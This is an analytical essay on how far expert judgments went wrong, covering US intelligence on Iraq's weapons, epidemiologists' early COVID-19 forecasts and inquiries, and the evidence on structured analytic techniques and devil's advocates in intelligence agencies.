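Jervis criticized the agencies for ignoring missing evidence, considering no alternatives and failing to tell readers how much they were inferring from Iraq's past. But he thought that even flawless work would have led them to report that Iraq probably, though not certainly, had active programs and a small stockpile. He compared the evidence to a case strong enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction. Kerr and colleagues also thought that reexamining the assumptions would probably not have changed the judgments.

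### How much of the error was avoidable

The WMD Commission and Jervis agreed more than his criticism of it suggests. The commission wrote that an estimate based openly on Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong but "far more defensible". They disagreed mainly about how close careful analysts could have come to the truth, and the commission thought analysts could have come much closer.

Jervis's question about hindsight helps sort the commission's findings. Relying on a known fabricator, miscounting sources and keeping doubts from Powell would have been mistakes even if inspectors had found the weapons. The commission based much of its case on failures like these. The charge that analysts clung to their assumptions is weaker, because people would have called the same behavior good judgment if Iraq had had the weapons.

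Jervis's complaint about comparisons is only partly fair to the commission, which studied Libya and called it a success because the agencies had judged its nuclear and chemical programs correctly. Wald wrote that many of the faults in the work on Iraq also appeared, to a lesser degree, in the work on Libya, so those faults can't fully explain the failure in Iraq. The commission credited the success in Libya to new ways of gathering information, which suggests that a lack of good information caused much of the failure in Iraq.

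The agreement among foreign intelligence services is weaker evidence than Jervis suggested, because the services' judgments were not independent. Curveball's reports came from Germany, and the American and British services had both relied on UN inspectors for much of what they knew.

Careful analysts could also have used contrary evidence. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons. Jervis could not explain why the agencies paid so little attention to this. Laipson wrote that UN inspectors began to doubt in the mid to late 1990s that banned stockpiles remained, but that US analysts tended to assume a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were.

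The agencies' judgment that Iraq probably had banned weapons may have been justified in October 2002, but it was much harder to defend by March 2003. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that fall, found nothing at a supposedly important biological site and saw the aluminum tubes being used as rocket parts. The agencies did not revise their judgments. Jervis called their failure to do so perhaps the best evidence of political influence, and suspected that analysts had stopped looking hard once they saw that war was coming.

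The Brier score, which here is the squared error of a single forecast, gives a rough idea of how much overconfidence worsened the agencies' judgment. Silberman later described their view as "90 percent certainty" that Saddam had the weapons, which scores 0.81. Sherman Kent's 75 percent for "probable" scores 0.56. If Jervis was right that sound analysis would have concluded the weapons were probable, about 30 percent of the agencies' error was avoidable, and the rest came from a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. These numbers are only an illustration, since the agencies never attached a probability to "high confidence".

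Better analysis might not have prevented the war. Jervis thought that once President Bush had moved toward war in the winter of 2001–2, new information would not have changed his mind, although doubts might have lost him the support of Powell and many Democrats.

### The recommendations

Many of the commission's 74 recommendations concerned organization, such as creating a national center to coordinate intelligence on the spread of weapons. In the report's *Analysis* chapter, the commissioners also urged the agencies to encourage competing analyses, review their finished work routinely and teach new analysts the lessons. Analytic standards and new techniques followed. The commissioners knew that earlier inquiries had reported many of the same faults, in some cases as far back as 1949, and insiders told them that the agencies had an almost perfect record of resisting outside advice.

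In June 2005, the White House accepted 70 of the 74 recommendations, according to PBS News Hour's *White House Orders Intelligence Changes Based on WMD Report* (2005). It rejected one, which was classified, and set three aside for further study. One of those three was to have the new director of national intelligence hold individual agencies accountable for past failures.

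## Finding the cause: epidemiology and the first months of COVID-19

Epidemiologists got new figures on COVID-19 every day, whereas analysts of Iraq's weapons often worked from information that was years old. Between January and mid-2020, while infections multiplied, epidemiologists corrected several shared mistakes about how fast cases were doubling, whether people without symptoms spread the virus, whether it spread through the air, and whether the pandemic would behave like influenza. These mistakes had different causes, and the field corrected them at different times.

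### How fast cases were doubling

On March 2, 2020, the modelers who advised the British government agreed that in the early Wuhan outbreak each infected person had infected two or three others on average (a number called R0) and cases had doubled every four to six days, according to a later summary by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Two weeks later, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which contained the best-known projections of the pandemic, used an R0 of 2.4 and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6.

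On March 20, a group based in Manchester told the government's scientific advisers that this was far too slow. In *UK covid-19 predictions*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues calculated that cases were doubling in less than three days in Britain and most of the European Union, and put R0 at about 4.5. At their estimated doubling time for Britain, 2.77 days, cases would grow 90-fold in the 18 days between March 2 and March 20, compared with 12-fold if they doubled every 5 days. Hospital admissions and deaths were growing at the same rate as cases, which suggested that the growth was not just an effect of faster testing.

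The group's tentative explanation was that most estimates of R0 came from early observations in Wuhan, which many infected people had left for the Chinese New Year. Cases inside Wuhan therefore grew more slowly than the epidemic as a whole, and early calculations for all of China gave faster growth. If this is right, the agreement among research groups was little evidence that their estimates were correct, because they were mostly using the same biased data.

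In January this was more bad luck than a fault, since nobody had another large outbreak to compare with Wuhan's. By mid-March, Italy, Spain, France and Germany all had data showing the faster growth, and the modelers should have switched to those data sooner.

### Spread without symptoms

Health agencies at first hoped to contain the virus by finding and isolating people who were ill, which had worked against SARS in 2003. This approach fails if people infect others before they feel ill.

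By early March, there was evidence that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. People typically developed symptoms about five days after infection. Yet by some estimates, the people they infected developed symptoms only about four days after they did. If so, the second person had, on average, caught the virus about a day before the first felt ill.

Ferguson and colleagues allowed for spread by people without symptoms, but assumed that people became infectious only 12 hours before their symptoms began. They also assumed that people who never had symptoms could infect others, though less easily. The modelers therefore underestimated this spread, while policies that told only sick people to stay home ignored it. In March, researchers tested residents of a nursing home in Washington State and found that more than half of those infected had no symptoms yet. US health officials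 began recommending face coverings for the general public on April 3.

Experts also underestimated the number of undetected infections. In surveys from March 2 to April 27, the American panel run by McAndrew and Reich estimated that testing had found 6 to 16 percent of US infections. Some later models put the share as low as 0.1 percent, and most implied that estimates from early March were 100 to 1,000 times too low. The panel's estimates matched those of models available at the time, perhaps because the experts had relied on them.

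### Spread through the air

The World Health Organization (WHO) held that the virus spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and droplets that soon fall to the ground. On March 28 it stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. But of the 61 people who had attended a choir practice in Washington State on March 10, 53 became confirmed or probable cases. Aerosol researchers later argued that virus lingering in the air was the most likely explanation. In July, after 239 scientists had backed an open letter about airborne spread, the WHO accepted that the virus might spread through the air in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms.

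This misjudgment probably did little harm to forecasts of deaths, because modelers can estimate how fast a virus spreads without knowing its route. It did more harm to advice about which precautions to take. For example, Ferguson and colleagues expected a ban on mass gatherings to have little effect, because people spend far less time at them than at home, work or school. But if virus builds up in the air, one person can infect much of a room in an evening. The WHO seems at fault for its error, because it presented as settled a claim that nobody had established.

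### Planning for influenza

Ferguson's team had adapted a simulation built for influenza planning, and set its rate of contact in schools to match infection rates among children in past influenza pandemics. The comparison with influenza was sometimes useful. *Domesticating models*, a study of how the British media and government used models, describes a newspaper article of February 10 that questioned reports of a 20 percent death rate. The journalist cited Ferguson's point that doctors had also missed many mild cases in the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, which suggested that the true rate was much lower. *Report 9* later put the rate at 0.9 percent of infections.

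The comparison did more damage by limiting which policies people considered. In the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009, governments had tried to slow the spread (mitigation), not stop it (suppression). *Imagining pandemics now, and then*, a history of pandemic planning, quotes Ferguson telling a colleague that before COVID-19 he had not thought suppression "really an option in the modern world", but China had shown him that it was possible.

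*Report 9*, published on March 16, abandoned the influenza strategy. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that under mitigation, demand for hospital care would exceed capacity many times over, and they recommended suppression for countries that could achieve it. Mahase (2020), in *Covid-19*, reported that the modeling had forced the British government to change its plan. The government told everyone to avoid contact with others as far as possible and ordered a lockdown a week later.

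### What experts forecast at the time

McAndrew and Reich invited 72 infectious disease modelers to join their panel, and 41 took part, with 15 to 22 answering each week. Five of the surveys asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The panel's median forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, all below the eventual count of 336,802. But in mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at 45 percent. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

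The panel did worse on the next few days. Recchia and colleagues looked up the forecasts that 18 of its members made on March 16 and 17. The panel's 80 percent range for reported cases on March 22 was 7,061 to 24,180, and the count was 33,404. Its range for March 29 was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 had thought possible. The 90 percent ranges that McAndrew and Reich later published did contain the March 22 count, so the panel's coverage looks good or bad depending on which range an auditor uses.

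In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert predicted the week's cases less accurately than a forecast that spread the probability evenly between the panel's lowest and highest guesses. Accuracy improved after the organizers began sending the experts weekly feedback on March 9. Case growth also slowed that spring, which made the questions easier.

Recchia and colleagues surveyed their 140 British experts mostly between April 7 and 12, when the lockdown was about two weeks old.

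| Question (to the end of 2020) | Experts' median | Outcome | Share of experts' 75 percent ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% |

The experts were too optimistic about Britain but thought the virus was more than twice as deadly worldwide as it actually was. Of the four outcomes, only the death count was observed directly, and the other three rely on fatality rates that Imperial College's COVID-19 team estimated that October.

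Ordinary overconfidence may explain the narrow ranges, since specialists in many fields give ranges that are too narrow. But epidemiologists do not always err toward optimism. Forecasts in the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too high, and only 37 percent came within 50 percent of the actual number of deaths.

### The Imperial College projections

*Report 9* contains a set of conditional projections. The first assumed that governments would do nothing and people would not change their behavior, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. In that case, they expected 81 percent of the population to catch the virus and 0.9 percent of those infected to die. Among the 65 million people of Great Britain, those rates would mean about 470,000 deaths. The full simulation, in which the risk of death depended on age, projected 510,000 deaths there and 2.2 million in the United States. The table shows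 their results for Great Britain, with the ranges that *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* took from the report.

| Condition | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | 510,000 (410,000 to 550,000) |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70 | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone and closed schools, for five months or longer | 20,000 (5,600 to 48,000) |

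The range for suppression is wide partly because the number of projected deaths depended on how soon a government acted. With an R0 of 2.6, the projection was 12,000 deaths if the measures began when intensive care cases reached 60, and 48,000 if they began at 400.

Critics who say the report was wrong usually compare its figure of 510,000 deaths with the actual toll. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* treats the figure as a prediction and notes that Ferguson repeated numbers of that size in interviews. The report's phrase "we would predict" encouraged this reading, but the report stated the condition next to the number from the start, and Britain did not meet it. By contrast, an earlier paper by Imperial College London (2020), dated March 2, did not include its warning that a reasonable worst case is not a forecast until it was later published.

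The case that the report was vindicated is also weak. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an estimate that lockdown measures had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by May 4. That number comes from another Imperial College model, in which only government measures could change how fast the virus spread. But many people had begun to stay home before the lockdown, and *Report 9* had said such changes were highly likely. Both models also estimated the course of an epidemic that never happened, so the second can't confirm the first.

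Part of the report can be checked, and its forecast was much too low. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* reports that Ferguson told members of Parliament on March 25 that deaths would probably not exceed about 20,000 with a lockdown and intense social distancing. Britain was already in lockdown, so his statement can be judged as a forecast. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports 45,130 deaths in England alone by June 1. The relaxation of the rules in May came too late to explain most of them.

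The error in doubling time probably contributed. It had little effect on the 510,000, because an unchecked epidemic infects most people whether it spreads quickly or slowly, but it made a great difference to the consequences of delay. Each week of delay multiplies infections by 2.6 if cases double every 5 days and by 5.8 if they double every 2.77 days.

An auditor can score conditional projections more fully if forecasters record one for each policy a government might choose. On May 4, McAndrew and Reich's panel forecast that Texas would have 1,358 new cases a day in mid-June if it kept loosening restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the first figure was off by 23 percent and the second by 54 percent.

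Even then, people can disagree about which condition came true. McAndrew and Reich judged that events in Georgia fitted the forecast for a state that had not loosened restrictions, because Georgia had extended its stay-at-home order for vulnerable people. Other researchers cited Georgia in the same weeks as a reopening that had not caused the predicted disaster.

### The argument over whether forecasting had failed

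Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner wrote *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, is known for criticizing unreliable medical research. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) paired their paper with an opposing one by Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters.

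Ioannidis and colleagues listed forecasts that had turned out far too high. New York had prepared for a need of up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care beds, but had 18,569 patients in the hospital and 4,908 in intensive care on the day its intensive care numbers first fell. A Massachusetts General Hospital model suggested that Georgia's reopening could lead to over 23,000 deaths within a month, and 896 people died. Ioannidis and colleagues also tested four models' next-day forecasts of deaths by state. In most states, each model came within 10 percent of the outcome less than a fifth of the time. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* later found that short-term case forecasts did worst when case numbers were changing rapidly.

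The forecasts also did harm. Hospitals that expected a surge of patients postponed cancer treatment, and New York moved infected patients into nursing homes to free beds. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed the forecasting failures on poor early data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, a lack of expertise in infectious disease and groupthink, among other causes. They thought modelers might be adjusting their results to fit the dominant view.

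Their own evidence does not support the charge of groupthink very well. In early June, eight models forecast US deaths for a single week about 20 days ahead, and the forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190. Modelers who were copying one another would have agreed more closely.

The choice of examples is a bigger weakness. Ioannidis and colleagues seem to have picked forecasts from news coverage after seeing how they turned out, and their tables of hospital and reopening forecasts include only ones they considered too high. One of these was correct. In June, Ashish Jha of Harvard said that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths sometime in September, and it did. Ioannidis and colleagues had objected that daily deaths had already dropped below the rate he described. The two expert surveys, which fixed their questions in advance, found that experts had mostly underestimated deaths.

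Ioannidis had also made a forecast that proved wrong. On April 9, news outlets quoted his estimate that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 that season, and by June 23 about 116,000 had. The statistician Andrew Gelman emphasized this error in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). Gelman also argued that several faults on the list applied to an antibody study Ioannidis had co-written, and that critics should not treat one flawed and much-publicized model, from the University of Washington, as typical of serious work. He defended Imperial College's models as imperfect but transparent, and disclosed that he had worked with one of its modelers.

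In a later version of the paper, under the heading "a fool's confession", Ioannidis conceded the point about his forecast more candidly than most forecasters in these fields have. He wrote that he had given a journalist the certainty that journalists want, and had not imagined that nursing homes were still unprotected.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued that the death tolls of pandemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the deaths. The average of past pandemics is then a poor guide to the next one, however many pandemics it includes, and a single-number forecast is useless even if it comes true.

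Uncertainty about the growth rate makes this worse. Suppose infections are equally likely to grow at a rate of 0.13 or 0.25 a day. After 30 days, one case becomes about 49 at the lower rate and 1,800 at the higher, an average of about 930. A modeler who used the middle rate, 0.19, would forecast only 300. Small errors in the growth rate therefore produce large errors in forecast deaths, and ignoring the uncertainty makes forecasts too low on average.

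Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modelers already report full distributions, and that the 72 historical pandemics used in the argument were a biased sample because the worst outbreaks are more likely to be remembered. Taleb and colleagues answered that they had deliberately studied only pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random subsets of 30 gave similar results. They compared early precautions to wearing a seat belt. Ioannidis and colleagues thought a long lockdown was more like forbidding all commuting, since it had large costs of its own.

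Taleb's side is more convincing about early action, and Ioannidis accepted that a short initial lockdown was justified. But Taleb's side offers little help in auditing forecasts. Taleb and colleagues wrote that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once people change their behavior in response to it. That is true of *Report 9*'s first projection, but it is a poor excuse for errors in a forecast of next-day deaths, which no policy could have changed in time.

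### The official inquiries

Two committees of the British House of Commons published the first major parliamentary review in October 2021. They found that the country's planning had focused too narrowly on influenza and that it had learned too little from SARS and other outbreaks. Ministers had mostly followed their scientific advisers in the first weeks. The committees took this close agreement as a sign of groupthink, which they believed had made Britain slow to learn from countries in East Asia.

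The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, has more power than a parliamentary committee because it can compel witnesses to testify. Its first report, in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It also found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and that advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent. Hallett recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge official plans.

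The second report covered the governments' decisions. UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". According to Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found that all four had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020, and that the delay could have caused more than 20,000 deaths. In another model, England could have avoided about 34,000 deaths by acting a week earlier. Both figures are projections of what would have happened if governments had acted sooner, and the gap between them is a reason to doubt their precision.

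Sweden's government appointed its own commission, which finished in February 2022. The commission supported the country's general approach of relying mostly on voluntary measures, but found that Sweden should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020. It also criticized the government for depending too much on a single body, the Public Health Agency, whose director-general alone was ultimately responsible for its assessments.

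British advisers accepted part of the criticism. Ferguson told members of Parliament in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry in 2023 that with hindsight the country had acted "a bit too late" in the first wave. Ferguson's remark that suppression had not seemed possible is the best defense of the early advice, but it also supports the charge of narrowness, because scientists who had worked on SARS in East Asia had seen governments stop a respiratory virus.

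Jervis's objection to the Iraq inquiries applies here too, since advisers who agree are not always wrong. Groupthink is a plausible explanation for why the influenza assumption persisted despite the evidence from China. It explains the error in the doubling time less well, because a more varied committee would have made the same mistake if all its members had used the Wuhan data.

Hallett's second report recommends open recruitment to the government's emergency scientific advisory group, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). That might have brought in someone who questioned the influenza plan. But Pellis's group, which corrected the doubling time, was already working with the government's modelers and needed to look at the European figures sooner.

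## Testing reforms: analytic standards, structured techniques and devil's advocates

After the intelligence failure on Iraq, US intelligence agencies changed how their analysts work without first measuring how accurate the analysts had been. Auditors therefore can't compare accuracy before and after the reforms, and have to rely on experiments, studies of trainees and the history of earlier reforms.

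Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, a few months before the WMD Commission reported. The act created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It also made the director responsible for sound analytic methods and for "red team" analysis, in which people deliberately argue against the agencies' own conclusions. In June 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set standards for written analysis. Reviewers rate a report as poor, fair, good or excellent on how well its writers did nine things:

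1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources
2. express and explain their uncertainty
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgments
4. analyze alternatives
5. address what matters to the reader, including implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain any change from earlier judgments
8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual information where it helps

The standards on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives address faults that the Iraq inquiries found. Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, a Georgetown University historian, ran the office that wrote the standards. In *The Cultural Revolution in Intelligence*, Tucker (2008) argued that with proper sourcing, Colin Powell might have learned that his account of Iraq's weapons came from one informant.

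### Competing hypotheses

The directive also encouraged structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to keep analysts from settling too early on one explanation. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. The analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then judges in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation does not help to choose between them. The analyst looks for evidence against each explanation and keeps the one with the least.

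The table applies this method to the information American analysts had in early October 1973, when Egyptian and Syrian forces were gathering near Israeli lines. It uses intelligence reports quoted in Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023).

| Evidence | Egypt and Syria are about to attack | They are exercising and guarding against an Israeli attack |
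|---|---|---|
| Syria is massing units near the front line | Consistent | Consistent |
| Egypt has been holding exercises since late September | Consistent, since exercises can hide preparations | Consistent |
| A Syrian officer calls the deployment defensive | Consistent, since he may be lying or uninformed | Consistent |
| War would be "suicidal" for Syria's president | Inconsistent | Consistent |

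The matrix favors the wrong explanation, which the analysts also chose without it. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. But the matrix also shows that the first three rows don't help choose between the explanations, and that the conclusion depends entirely on the last row, an assumption about Syria's president. Israeli analysts had made a similar assumption, known as "the concept". According to Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty*, they believed that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. An analyst who noticed how much depended on the last row might have questioned it. Otherwise, the matrix would have supported the same wrong answer.

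The method also leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose one in twenty such buildups leads to war, and a new report is three times as likely before a war as before an exercise. The report raises the chance of war from 5 percent to about 14 percent, so an exercise is still about six times as likely as war. In the matrix, the report would count against an exercise, and the analyst might conclude that war was coming.

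Experiments suggest that this is a real problem. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had recently learned the method with others from the same cohort who reasoned in their own way. Both groups assigned probabilities to several explanations of the same evidence. Those who used the method were marginally less accurate. Their probabilities were also less coherent, meaning that they contradicted one another more. It would be incoherent, for example, to give a 40 percent chance that one of a country's two neighbors carried out an attack, but a 25 percent chance to each neighbor.

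Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the 50 analysts in this experiment used the information. Those using analysis of competing hypotheses were less likely to take account of how common each possibility was. The researchers had chosen a problem in which some possibilities were much more common than others, which is where the method should do worst. But real intelligence questions are often like this, since most military buildups don't end in war. A 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

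An experiment with 50 analysts and one problem can't rule out a modest benefit, and a paper exercise leaves out much of an analyst's job. Heuer doubted that such experiments could settle the matter. In 2010, when colleagues suggested testing his method, he replied that listing several hypotheses and checking the evidence against each was obviously better than starting with one. If a test did not copy exactly how the agencies used the method, he would be inclined to "stick with my common sense judgment". His reasoning is plausible, but so was the reasoning behind many medical treatments that failed when doctors tested them.

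### Whether rigorous reports are more accurate

Standards help little if reviewers can't agree on whether a report meets them. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, cite a study by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues of people applying the Directive 203 ratings. Individual raters were unreliable, but the reliability of groups of three was good to excellent. Averaging removes much of the noise in the ratings. For example, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.4, the averages of two groups of three should correlate at about 0.67. But groups can agree because they share a preference, such as for long reports, so their agreement doesn't show that highly rated reports are more accurate.

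Manger and van der Weide tested this using reports from a four-week course for junior analysts in the Dutch armed forces. They collected 248 reports written between 2018 and 2024 and dropped those that contained no forecast, gave no probability or could not yet be checked, which left 105. Two raters trained until they agreed closely, then scored each report on seven of the nine standards, from 0 to 3 each. The researchers searched news archives to see whether each forecast event had happened. They converted the analysts' probability words into numbers with the Dutch forces' own table, in which "likely", for example, means 60 to 90 percent.

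The average report earned 8.2 of 21 points for rigor and a Brier score of 0.185. Since 30 percent of the events happened, always forecasting 30 percent would have scored 0.21, so the trainees did only slightly better. More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was modest (0.36 in absolute value). The link was stronger when the researchers scored forecasts only on whether they were on the right side of 50 percent. Among the 80 forecasts above or below 50 percent, the correct ones came from clearly more rigorous reports.

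The other 25 forecasts amounted to 50-50, and they also came from less rigorous reports than the correct forecasts did. Only 28 percent of the events in these forecasts happened, so "unlikely" would have been a better answer. Trainees may have said 50-50 to avoid committing themselves.

However, the individual ratings for describing sources, separating evidence from assumptions and analyzing alternatives had no significant relationship with the Brier score. These standards address the Iraq failure most directly. The lack of a relationship may be partly because the trainees used only public sources and generally described them poorly, which left little good practice to measure.

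The study also can't show that rigor caused the accuracy, because able trainees may both write better reports and forecast better. Outcome bias could also explain the link, since the raters were reading about real events whose outcomes could already be known, and a report looks better argued to someone who knows that it was right. The course taught structured techniques to everyone, so the study has no comparison group of analysts who had not learned them.

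### The critics and the reformers

Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue more broadly that the techniques spread because influential officials endorsed them and other countries' agencies copied the Americans, without anyone showing that they worked. They also think agencies worry too much about bias and neglect noise. Training that warns only against overconfidence may make analysts underconfident, and the Canadian analysts were already underconfident.

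Mandel and Tetlock argue that structured techniques may even add noise, because they leave analysts many small decisions. In the 1973 matrix, one analyst might mark a cell "consistent" because a buildup is likely if war is coming, while another might ask a different question, whether war is likely given a buildup. Two analysts can therefore follow the same steps, fill in the cells differently and reach different conclusions.

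This criticism is fair, but the main problem in Iraq was shared error rather than noise, since nearly all the agencies erred in the same direction. Reducing noise would make individual reports more reliable but leave the shared error in place. A method that everyone uses could even increase shared error, much as pollsters' results converged after they adopted the same weighting. Some officials similarly feared that a new joint course for analysts from all the agencies would encourage groupthink, while Tucker thought that mixing the analysts would broaden the debate. Either effect is possible, and researchers could find out by comparing the correlation between agencies' errors before and after the course began.

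Thomas Fingar, who led the reform of analysis from 2005 to 2008, defends it on other grounds. In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) writes that most of the standards repackaged what good analysts already did. He wanted analysts to trust colleagues in other agencies and consult them more. His office built a directory of analysts' expertise and an online workspace called A-Space, where they could share drafts. Within weeks, over 90 percent were using A-Space. He thinks the quality of analysis improved. As evidence that confidence in it returned, he reports that President Bush told him he had restored the president's trust in the agencies' analysis.

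Readers' confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, since people also trust forecasts that turn out wrong. If the standards mostly described existing good practice, they can't have done much for the best analysts. John Gentry, a critic of the reforms cited by Manger and van der Weide, thinks they helped new and weak analysts but gave experienced ones little guidance, though he did not measure this either.

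Tucker cited the 2007 estimate on Iran as a success. In 2005 the agencies had concluded that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons, but in 2007 they judged that it had stopped designing them in 2003. Reviewers in Tucker's office checked the estimate's sources, assumptions and alternatives before it came out. The example shows that the agencies were willing to contradict themselves, which they had failed to do over Iraq in early 2003. But they had also collected new information about Iran, so the standards may not explain the change. Like the critics, Tucker wanted frequent scientific testing of the agencies' practices, and she wrote that analysts could not be expected to take a new tool's value on faith.

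### Devil's advocates in Israel and the United States

A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the prevailing view. After the 1973 war, Israel set up a devil's advocate office within military intelligence, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*. Pascovich's *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* describes the aim as encouraging doubt among analysts and decision makers, sometimes through artificial arguments. The CIA's journal reprinted an article about the Israeli office in 1985.

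On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza surprised Israel, fifty years after the failure that led it to create its devil's advocate office. One failure in half a century doesn't prove that the office was useless. To judge it, an auditor would need a record of each time its staff challenged the prevailing view and how each challenge turned out. The auditor would also have to find out whether the staff shared the mistaken assumption behind a failure or challenged it and were ignored. If they shared it, the office needs different people, but if commanders don't listen, even a perfect devil's advocate will not prevent a surprise.

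The American attempt began at the same time. The US agencies had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and Marchio traces what happened next. That October William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff tried out devil's advocates on three occasions and then interviewed senior officials about making the role permanent. Most of the officials opposed it, for several reasons:

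- Everyone knows that a devil's advocate is playing a role, which pushes the advocate toward extreme positions.
- Analysts can deal with disagreements better among themselves, early in the work.
- Policymakers would not know what to do with a contrary view that the agencies did not actually believe.

George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, added that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. Richard Shryock, whose staff had studied the 1973 failure, wanted the advocate to be someone without the analysts' preconceptions who could point out what they had overlooked. He cared less about presenting dissent to policymakers. In February 1975 another senior official proposed a compromise in which Colby's deputy for national estimates would appoint an advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial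 or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. Shryock's staff had already noted in its report that managers tended to prefer the options least likely to have any real effect.

A related experiment followed in 1976, when outside critics competed with government analysts in assessing the Soviet Union. The outsiders who examined missile accuracy and air defenses worked constructively, but the group that examined Soviet aims wrote a polemic, soon leaked, arguing that the agencies were underestimating the Soviet threat. The WMD Commission later warned against repeating the group's mistake of criticizing in only one direction, which adds a bias of its own.

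The United States created permanent roles for challenging conventional analysis only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two days later, the director of central intelligence ordered a "Red Cell" to write unconventional analyses, and the Defense Intelligence Agency appointed a devil's advocate. Marchio considers the Red Cell a success. But it did not prevent the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq, even though the CIA had set it up more than a year earlier. It could hardly have done so, because its task was to provoke thought, not to check the agencies' judgments.

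### Assigned and real dissent

The officials' complaint about role-playing has a statistical basis. Suppose a consensus is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a sincere colleague objects to half of the wrong views and a tenth of the right ones. When that colleague objects, the chance that the consensus is wrong rises to about 36 percent. An advocate ordered to object every time does so whether the consensus is right or wrong, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 10 percent. Only the quality of the advocate's arguments can then give analysts a reason to revise it.

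Experiments suggest that an assigned devil's advocate is better than no critic, but a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups using a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of three versions of a devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three.

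An intelligence agency has reason to protect the dissenters it already has. The Energy Department's experts sincerely dissented on Iraq's aluminum tubes, so no devil's advocate was needed to invent their objection. Assigned critics make more sense where nobody dissents, as with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

### Whether failures are inevitable

Richard Betts, a political scientist who had worked on the staff of the US National Security Council, thought that none of these remedies would prevent failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that evidence is ambiguous, judgment is uncertain and reforms decay with time. He also thought that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and that most proposed remedies, including devil's advocates, either take more time than leaders have or cause new problems while solving old ones.

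Any measure that produces more warnings will also produce more false alarms, and each false alarm weakens the next warning. Before the 1973 war, Israel's commanders rated an attack more likely in May than they did in October. None came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, had less credibility when he later challenged the intelligence officers. Betts also repeats a story about a British official who rejected predictions of war every year from 1903 to 1950 and boasted of having been wrong only twice. His record was excellent if every year counts equally, but his forecasts were useless to anyone who needed warning of the two world wars.

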